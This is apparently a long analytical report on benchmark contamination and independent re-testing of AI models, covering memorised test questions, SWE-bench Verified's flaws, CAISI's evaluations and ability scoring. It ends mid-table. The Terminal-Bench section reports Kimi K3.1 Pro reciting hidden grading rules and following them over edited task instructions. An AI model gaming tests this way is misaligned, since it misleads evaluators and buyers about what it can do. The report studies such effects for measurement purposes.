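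A truncated question still gives the model a hint. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoided this by checking whether models would write out test questions that were nowhere in the prompt. They used base models, which have been through the first and longest stage of training but not the later stages that produce an assistant. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. In one programming exercise it also reproduced a typo, "examble".

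Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems in full, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. Open-weight developers differ a lot in how well they keep tests out of their data.

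The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This method is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how ERNIE did on the questions it didn't recite.

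| Benchmark | Questions ERNIE recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Share solved of the questions it didn't recite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it didn't recite, though there were only six of these on HumanEval. Memory may therefore have added much less to its scores than the recalculation suggests, or ERNIE may have seen those questions too and not written them out. In general, failure to recite is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test, since a model can remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

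### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

An agent's output can also reveal knowledge of how a benchmark grades it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 hides its grading tests from the model during a task, but the benchmark is public. Qin and colleagues describe a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of attempts. The older Kimi K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

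Qin and colleagues repeated the test and found a similar but smaller effect. K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks and K3 in 1. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks and K3 in 6. In one task the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices.

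A music student could also give sensible ranges for those voices, so that example alone proves little. An automatic judge did the counting and may have mistaken good guesses for memory. But both problems apply equally to Kimi K3, so the difference between the two versions is hard to explain without some exposure to the tests.

This casts some doubt on K3.1 Pro's top score in Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The number of points the model gained is unknown, because it might have passed some of those tasks anyway.

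### New questions and altered ones

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from AI, and the researchers checked that the new set, GSM1k, was similar to the old one in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who could solve the problems.

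Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization probably explained only part of the drop. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many of the new problems.

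GSM1k would not have caught a developer that trained on imitations of GSM8K. *CleanScore* (2026) shows the same limitation in a different kind of audit. It reanalysed results from 74 copies of a small Llama model that researchers had deliberately contaminated in known amounts. Its measure of contamination was 0.187 for copies trained on the test itself and −0.012 for copies trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions. A contamination detector should ignore legitimate practice, but a detector that does so can't show how closely a developer's practice tasks resembled the test.

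Annual competitions supply new questions, so testers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Higher scores on the older questions suggest that the model saw them in training. Qwen2.5 showed a similar pattern when it recalled AIME 2024 but not AIME 2025. Scores are harder to interpret than recall because one year's exam may be harder than the last. Developers can also add data from after the announced cutoff in later stages of training.

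Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, published in October 2026 by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by asking for lowercase file names, and updates the solutions and tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. With only 89 tasks, the difference between the drops could easily be due to chance.

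A model that has memorised a task will tend to give the original solution even after the task is altered, so a large drop in score is a warning, though it could also mean that the altered tasks are harder. Making smaller changes doesn't solve this, because a model may still recognise a memorised question when it is reworded. *CleanScore* cites a 2025 study of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the meaning of the questions gave significant protection on all five benchmarks tested.

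### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding score in model releases. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 for the Verified version (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

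OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for distrusting the benchmark. The first is that many of the tasks were still unfair. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test, for instance, required a specific function name that the problem report never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that had not seen the benchmark before would struggle to score much above 84%.

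The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One involved the web software Django, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem report didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the point that Django had probably added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official solution, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so the results don't show how much contamination had raised any model's score.

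A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on the answers, because the fixes are also in the projects' own code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found more than 85% of the source projects for six bug-fixing benchmarks in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

*BenchChecker* also detects contamination, and it works on closed models because it needs only their text output. It first tests whether a model has seen a project. The researchers pick lines that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere, cut them off before a word that the context doesn't reveal, and ask the model to continue. If the model had a 10% chance of guessing each word by luck, it would get 6 or more of 20 right only about 1% of the time. The researchers then check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training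 cutoff. If it was, they count the task as contaminated.

When the contaminated tasks were removed, the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had a solve rate over 20% lower, in relative terms, on tasks that take a person one to four hours. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025. The researchers think this is because newer models generalise better, which may be right. Stronger models also solve most tasks whether or not they have seen them, which would hide the effect of contamination.

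The remaining tasks may also be unusual. A fix that disappeared before the cutoff was often in code that people kept rewriting, and bugs in such code may be harder to repair. In that case, scores would fall even if the models had memorized nothing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

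This second withdrawal was about bad tasks, not contamination, although the two are hard to separate. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, about 30 of them mainly because the tests were too lenient. That leaves about 170 whose tests or instructions OpenAI considered unfair. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least two dozen of those 170. Memorization could explain those passes, but so could lucky guesses or an overly strict review.

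DeepSWE avoids the problem of public fixes because its creators wrote all 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects. Its tests also check what the software does, not how the model wrote it. This protects the benchmark at launch, but perhaps not for long, because Kimi and DeepSeek fell by 13 to 16 points on 89 of its tasks after small changes.

### Are open-weight models more contaminated?

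The 2026 studies don't settle whether open-weight developers are more careless than closed ones about training on test questions, because most of the detailed evidence comes from studies that covered only one group or the other. Qin and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and OpenAI questioned only closed ones. The most convincing check is to let a base model keep writing after its answer, but the leading closed labs don't release their base models, so open-weight developers are easier to catch.

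Modified open-weight models are more plausibly at greater risk. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) points out that anyone can fine-tune such a model or merge it with others, and may accidentally add test questions in doing so. It cites estimated contamination rates of 1% to 45% across six benchmarks for more than 15 models, some of them fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. This is a reason to distrust an unknown developer's modified Llama, but not to assume that Moonshot or DeepSeek has worse data than OpenAI.

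### Leaks from held-out tests

Keeping questions unpublished prevents ordinary contamination, but testing a closed model still requires sending them to the developer's servers. The developer could store them, work out the answers and train on them later, unless an agreement prevents it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, acknowledges some risk of leakage for its "semi-private" questions, because it has sent them to commercial APIs.

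Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines or through a hosting company that promises not to keep any data, so the developer never sees the questions. *How far behind are open models?* points out that any leak of questions to developers through testing would therefore favour closed models and make the gap look larger than it is. OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath's problems has the same effect.

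Some benchmarks are private only at first. *Financial Touchstone*, a set of questions about companies' annual reports, stayed off the public web until its formal release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used it to compare twenty models, and checked for remaining contamination by comparing models with different training cutoffs. It also warns that such a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam instead, but outsiders can't check a secret test for broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro.

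### What a lower private score can mean

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more time on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* takes this as a sign that open-weight developers fail to filter test data out of their training data, train to the test, or both. That is a reasonable guess, but the same pattern can appear even when no model has seen the test.

Saturation is one reason the gap between two models can be wider on a private test than on a public one. Suppose one model's odds of solving any task are three times another's. If the better model scores 95% on an easy public test, the weaker one scores 86%. If the better model scores 60% on a hard private test, the weaker one scores 33%. The gap grows from 9 points to 27 although neither model has seen either test. In practice, saturation and contamination often occur together. *The Benchmark Ceiling*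 (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked.

The private test may also cover skills that the model lacks. Amazon's AI SWE test, for example, is based on work in Amazon's own businesses. Another possibility is that the model ran badly. *How far behind are open models?* warns that bugs at outside hosting companies can quietly lower an open-weight model's scores. Rerunning a public test on the same host would reveal most such faults.

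To separate contamination from difficulty, testers need a comparison model of similar strength that can't have seen either test. If a new model drops from 80% on the public test to 60% on the private one, and the comparison model drops from 78% to 61%, harder tasks probably account for about 17 of the new model's 20-point drop, leaving about 3 points that need a different explanation.

A benchmark's creators can make it easier to detect whether a model has seen the test by splitting the questions at random before release and publishing only half. The two halves then test the same skills at the same difficulty, so a later model that does much better on the published half has almost certainly seen it. Training on imitations of the questions would raise scores on both halves equally, so detecting that requires testing the model on altered tasks or a different kind of work.

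In Amazon's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE by 6.6 points. Kimi lost 15.8 points when the tasks were changed. The missing comparison is Opus 5.5's score on the same 89 altered tasks, which would be fairly cheap to get. If Opus lost about as much, the altered tasks are probably just harder. If it lost only a few points, Kimi's lead on the original tasks probably came from familiarity with them.

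## Running the tests again independently

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

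To check its own set-up, CAISI reran one of the tests for which DeepSeek had published results, and the scores matched. CAISI didn't accuse DeepSeek of misreporting any score. The two estimates differ by six months mainly because they are based on different tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the nine are held out: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

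| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | none given |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
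| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest maths | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest maths | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest maths | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall ability (points) | All five fields | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The Opus 4.6 column is the most direct test of DeepSeek's claim, because DeepSeek's figures implied that the two models were about equal. CAISI found rough parity on the six public benchmarks outside hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of them, one point lower on GPQA-Diamond and five points lower on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, none of which are in DeepSeek's technical report.

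Secrecy can't fully explain the larger gaps, because the hacking challenges are public. The difference is also partly due to saturation, since all four models scored at least 90% on all three maths contests, leaving little room for a gap there.

The difference is clearest on the two software tests. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Both models may have been trained on some of the public bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Broken tasks also limit scores on that test to about 84%, and GPT-5.5 was close to that limit.

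Two newer closed models passed that ceiling in CAISI's July tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%, and its restricted model Mythos Preview scored 90%. Having memorized the original fixes may have helped them. They might also have received partial credit on broken tasks, because CAISI describes its score as the share of test cases passed.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including its system prompt and maximum reasoning. It then compared its GPQA-Diamond score with the one DeepSeek published to rule out mistakes in the set-up. The scores matched, which makes a badly garbled prompt or damaged weights unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond consists of single-answer multiple-choice questions, so this check could miss a fault that appears only after dozens of commands in a long agent task.

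CAISI ran the agent tasks with a simple general-purpose harness from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and set a fixed token budget for each task.

### How nine scores become one number

CAISI estimates models' overall ability with a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. When students answer different questions, their raw marks are hard to compare. IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

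The version it uses has one formula:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

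Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on their difference in ability. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in odds.

GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek, so its odds are about three times DeepSeek's.

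A factor of 14 is consistent with the benchmark scores, even though GPT-5.5's overall odds on PortBench are only about four and a half times DeepSeek's. The factor applies to each task separately, and averaging across tasks of differing difficulty shrinks it. Suppose DeepSeek has a 99% chance on an easy task, 50% on a medium one and 1% on a very hard one, which averages 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5's chances are 99.9%, 93% and 12%. These average only 69%, because GPT-5.5 can hardly improve on the easy task and still usually fails the hard one.

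CAISI gives each of the two ability figures a 95% margin of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the ratio of odds is between 11 and 18. The choice of tests adds a larger uncertainty that those margins don't include. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about equal to Opus 4.6 at contest maths and well behind it at rewriting software, and a single ability figure can't show both. The total also depends on how the fields are weighted. Abstract reasoning has one benchmark in the table and maths has three, but each field counts for a fifth of the total. An evaluator who cared mostly about science and maths could use the same results to put the model much closer to the frontier.

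### What a solved task costs

DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on price. CAISI compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. GPT-5.4 mini's overall ability score of 749, give or take 46, is statistically indistinguishable from DeepSeek's 800.

For each benchmark, CAISI took the tasks that both models solved and compared what each cost to run on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than the other model's.

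| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, meaning text the model has already processed. An agent sends its growing record of commands and results back to the model at every step, so most of the input can be cached. That pricing should favour DeepSeek on long tasks, as long as it doesn't need many more steps.

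The cost comparison excludes PortBench, where partial scores didn't fit the method, and ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. The evidence for DeepSeek's price advantage therefore comes entirely from public benchmarks. The method also leaves out money spent on failed attempts. This matters little when two models have similar ability, but a buyer choosing between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 has to count it. For example, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 44% of the time would cost about $2.27 per success, while one that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 78% of the time would cost about $1.92.

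### GLM-5.2 and a missing prompt

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It called the model the strongest open one on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the first claim was probably right, but it did not find GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below both Opus 4.8, which scored 61%, and the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier.

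Z.ai's claim is narrower than it sounds because it's qualified by token consumption. Results at equal token use can differ from results when each model reasons without a token limit. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum reasoning with a cap on tokens, so it didn't test exactly what Z.ai claimed. Still, even on SWE-bench Verified, a standard public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

CAISI's two reports also show how much an overall result depends on the method. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on every non-hacking benchmark in the July table, with GLM-5.2 slightly behind on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model from December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to one from August 2025. GLM-5.2's better hacking scores probably explain some of the four-month difference. But CAISI also refitted its scale for the July report, and the new results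 table did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly. The two dates therefore don't show that GLM-5.2 was four months more advanced than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on the maths benchmarks depended partly on a prompt that contains no mathematical advice. The prompt, which Z.ai recommends, tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, which would have put GLM-5.2 last among the five models in the table on all three contests instead of roughly level with the rest.

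CAISI doesn't explain the drop. The model may have been trained heavily on that answer format, or the grading software may have sometimes failed to find the final answer without it. Either way, an outsider who left out the developer's instructions would have reported a weakness in maths that customers could fix with one line of text. So a developer's recommended settings are a reasonable starting point for an independent test, as xAI's prompt was for testing Grok 4's proofs.

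### Kimi K3.1 Pro: two sets of high scores

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Artificial Analysis also published high scores for it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from both Moonshot and Artificial Analysis. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, reprints Moonshot's full table, so readers can compare the two sets of results line by line.

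| Benchmark | Moonshot's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3% | 73% |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1846 | 1846 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 70.0%, with tools | 52% |
| GDP.pdf | 85.7%, with Python | 31% |

Only the Terminal-Bench result clearly confirms one of Moonshot's own measurements. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the more precise figure of 67.2%. A gap of 1.5 points is about as small as anyone could expect between separate runs.

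The next two results, on AutomationBench-AA and GDPval-AA, agree very probably because Moonshot copied both rows from Artificial Analysis. Both tests are Artificial Analysis's own versions of tests of office work, and the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 also match. Copying the results is acceptable, but readers shouldn't count the matching numbers as two measurements.

The testers measured different things in the last two results, so these are less alarming than they look. On Humanity's Last Exam, Moonshot let the models use tools, and tools raised Grok 4's score there by 13 points. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, Moonshot let the models use Python, while Artificial Analysis reports an "all-pass" score, which, judging by its name, requires an answer to pass every check. A model that gets most details right can score much lower under that rule than under a lenient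 one.

These choices can also change which model scores higher. Moonshot reports that, with tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam by 70.0% to 67.7%, but Artificial Analysis reports that Opus 5.5 leads by 61% to 52%. Kimi leads on GDP.pdf in both sets of results.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (2026) highlights the footnotes in Moonshot's launch post. Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It took rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. On one test of financial documents, it gave rivals' runs a zero if they had looked up the reference answers online. Maier finds that rule reasonable but notes that Moonshot stood to benefit from it. But Moonshot also published some results where Kimi was far behind, including 38.1% against GPT-6 Astra's 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

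Amazon's figures are a third source for checking the coding scores. On DeepSWE, Moonshot reports 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2% for Opus 5.5, while Amazon's figures put Kimi 6.6 points ahead. Amazon gave Kimi a higher score than Moonshot did, even though Amazon was launching a competitor to it. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and both leads are compatible with a tie.

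Artificial Analysis also tested the previous model, Kimi K3. From K3 to K3.1 Pro, scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 58% to 73% on AutomationBench-AA, from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 23% to 25% on the physics test CritPt. Uneven gains are unsurprising, because Moonshot had put a lot of extra training into agent tasks. But part of the Terminal-Bench gain, by far the largest, may not reflect skill, because K3.1 Pro sometimes recites that benchmark's hidden grading rules, which K3 almost never does.

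Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on the old version of its Intelligence Index and, within days, 46 on a new version with more private tests. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) points out that the new version also gives much more weight to practical agent tasks. Open-weight models did about as well as a closed one on at least one private test in the new version, FrontierCode 2.0. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%. The test has 132 tasks, so these differences are too small to rank the three models.

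### Doubts about the tester

CAISI's evaluations are open to criticism too. PortBench is secret, so outsiders can't check it for broken tasks. In May, CAISI promised to describe the benchmark in detail later, which would help without revealing the tasks.

CAISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 on PortBench, with an error of 5.4. If that is a standard error across independent tasks, PortBench can't have many more than 80 tasks, since a larger set would give a smaller error. Even so, GPT-5.5's lead of 34 points is nearly six times the combined error, so luck can't explain it. An unfair set of tasks could explain it, but only if the tasks were unfair to DeepSeek in particular.

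The remaining evidence doesn't depend on trusting PortBench. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, and an independent foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on the hacking challenges.

A more serious worry is that CAISI, like a developer, has a conflict of interest. Its conflict is political, because the department it belongs to has already announced the conclusion it prefers. When CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government's AI plan also directs CAISI to assess the systems of "adversary" countries.

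Committing to the benchmarks in advance protects against choosing tests after seeing the scores, but an evaluator can still pick tests that it expects to favour one side. CAISI's presentation is also selective in places. One chart in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside a group of CAISI's on which the model lags. The chart leaves out the maths and science results, on which DeepSeek did well.

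But CAISI has also published results that its department can't have wanted. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 its comparison favoured DeepSeek on most benchmarks, a result it listed among its key findings. It also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of every American one. The tables don't look rigged, though the political interest is a good reason to read them in full and ignore the press statements.

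### Token limits and general-purpose harnesses

Testing every model the same way can still favor some over others. CAISI gives every model the same simple harness and token budget, and it acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The comparison would be skewed if this setup lowered open-weight models' scores more than closed models'.

Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, allows a rough check. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* says Moonshot reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 71.3% for its model and 74.9% for GPT-5. When CAISI tested both in its own set-up in 2025, they scored 56.2% and 63.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking's score fell by 15 points and GPT-5's by 12, which widened the gap from 3.6 points to 6.8. Chance could easily produce a change of that size, since CAISI's two scores each have a standard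 error of about 2 points. One pair of models can't rule out a disadvantage of a few points for open-weight models, but it provides no evidence of one large enough to explain the PortBench results.

The token limit could matter more for models that write a lot. CAISI allows 500,000 "weighted tokens" for a SWE-bench task and a million for PortBench. Each output token counts fully, each new input token counts 23%, and every input token, including repeats, counts another 2%. An agent might write 100,000 tokens, read 200,000 new ones and, through constant rereading, process 10 million input tokens in total. It would use 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens, which is within the SWE-bench limit. If it needed twice as many steps, it would write more and reread a longer record each time, so it would run out before finishing.

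Moonshot's models use more tokens than most. Kimi K2 Thinking used 140 million on Artificial Analysis's index, more than any other model tested at the time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million on a later version of the index, against a median of 87 million. CAISI doesn't report how many of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts hit the token limit. That number would be easy to publish and would show whether more tokens might have helped.

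Giving each model the same number of tokens is also only one way to make a test fair. Buyers usually have a budget in dollars. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output tokens cost a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2's, so a limit of $20 per task would let Kimi write four times as much. CAISI's test falls between one with equal spending limits, which would probably favor open-weight models more, and one with no limits, which would show the most each model can do.

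### Whose machines run the model

An outside host can lower an open-weight model's scores by compressing the weights to save memory, shortening the context window or mishandling the model's tool-call format. Moonshot evidently considers this a problem, since Kimi's research pages include a "Vendor Verifier" for checking outside hosts.

CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, instead of using a host. It warns that the developers' own APIs and other hosts may give different results, especially on safety and security tests. CAISI's results therefore apply to the weights, and a customer who rents the model elsewhere may get worse results.

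Evaluators who run the weights themselves also have to decide how to host the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had to choose between the original weights, which use 16 bits per number, and a compressed version that uses 8. It chose the compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own customers. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that compression hadn't lowered performance much. Hosting mistakes can only hurt the open-weight side of a comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models, presumably properly.

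Outsiders can't do the same for a closed model, because its developer controls which version they can use and with what settings. In its July capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that the public can't get, with some safeguards turned off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. A university in Europe or China could therefore repeat the public tests in the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek columns of CAISI's table, but for the closed models it would have to rely on CAISI's scores or test under slightly different conditions.

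Repeating even the open-weight half of the tests takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro's Hugging Face page gives a short command for starting the model, but the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, as 问舟 notes, and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each. One H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so even the 4-bit version needs at least ten chips just to hold the weights. In practice, only well-funded laboratories, companies and governments can check the largest open-weight models on their own machines.

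Artificial Analysis published its launch scores in October, before the weights were out, so it almost certainly tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, as it would a closed model. The tasks and grading were independent, but Moonshot controlled the model being tested. Since 4 November, anyone with enough chips has been able to check whether the downloadable version performs as well. According to EconoTimes, Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 46 to 47 on the new Intelligence Index in early December, but that is evidence about the downloadable version only if Artificial Analysis tested the downloaded weights.

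## Turning scores into months behind the frontier

On the Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. A gap of 31 points means little to anyone who doesn't work with the index, so most comparisons express it as time. The usual method is to find the first day any closed model had reached the open-weight model's score, then count the days from then until the open-weight model's release. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same score levels when it came out on 20 January 2025, so it was 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind at those levels.

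### Three lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka used this method with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations. The first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. The length of the lag depends on which end date is used.

| Count stops at | Days after Fable 5.1 | Question it answers |
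|---|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot put the model on its API | 52 | How far was Moonshot behind Anthropic? |
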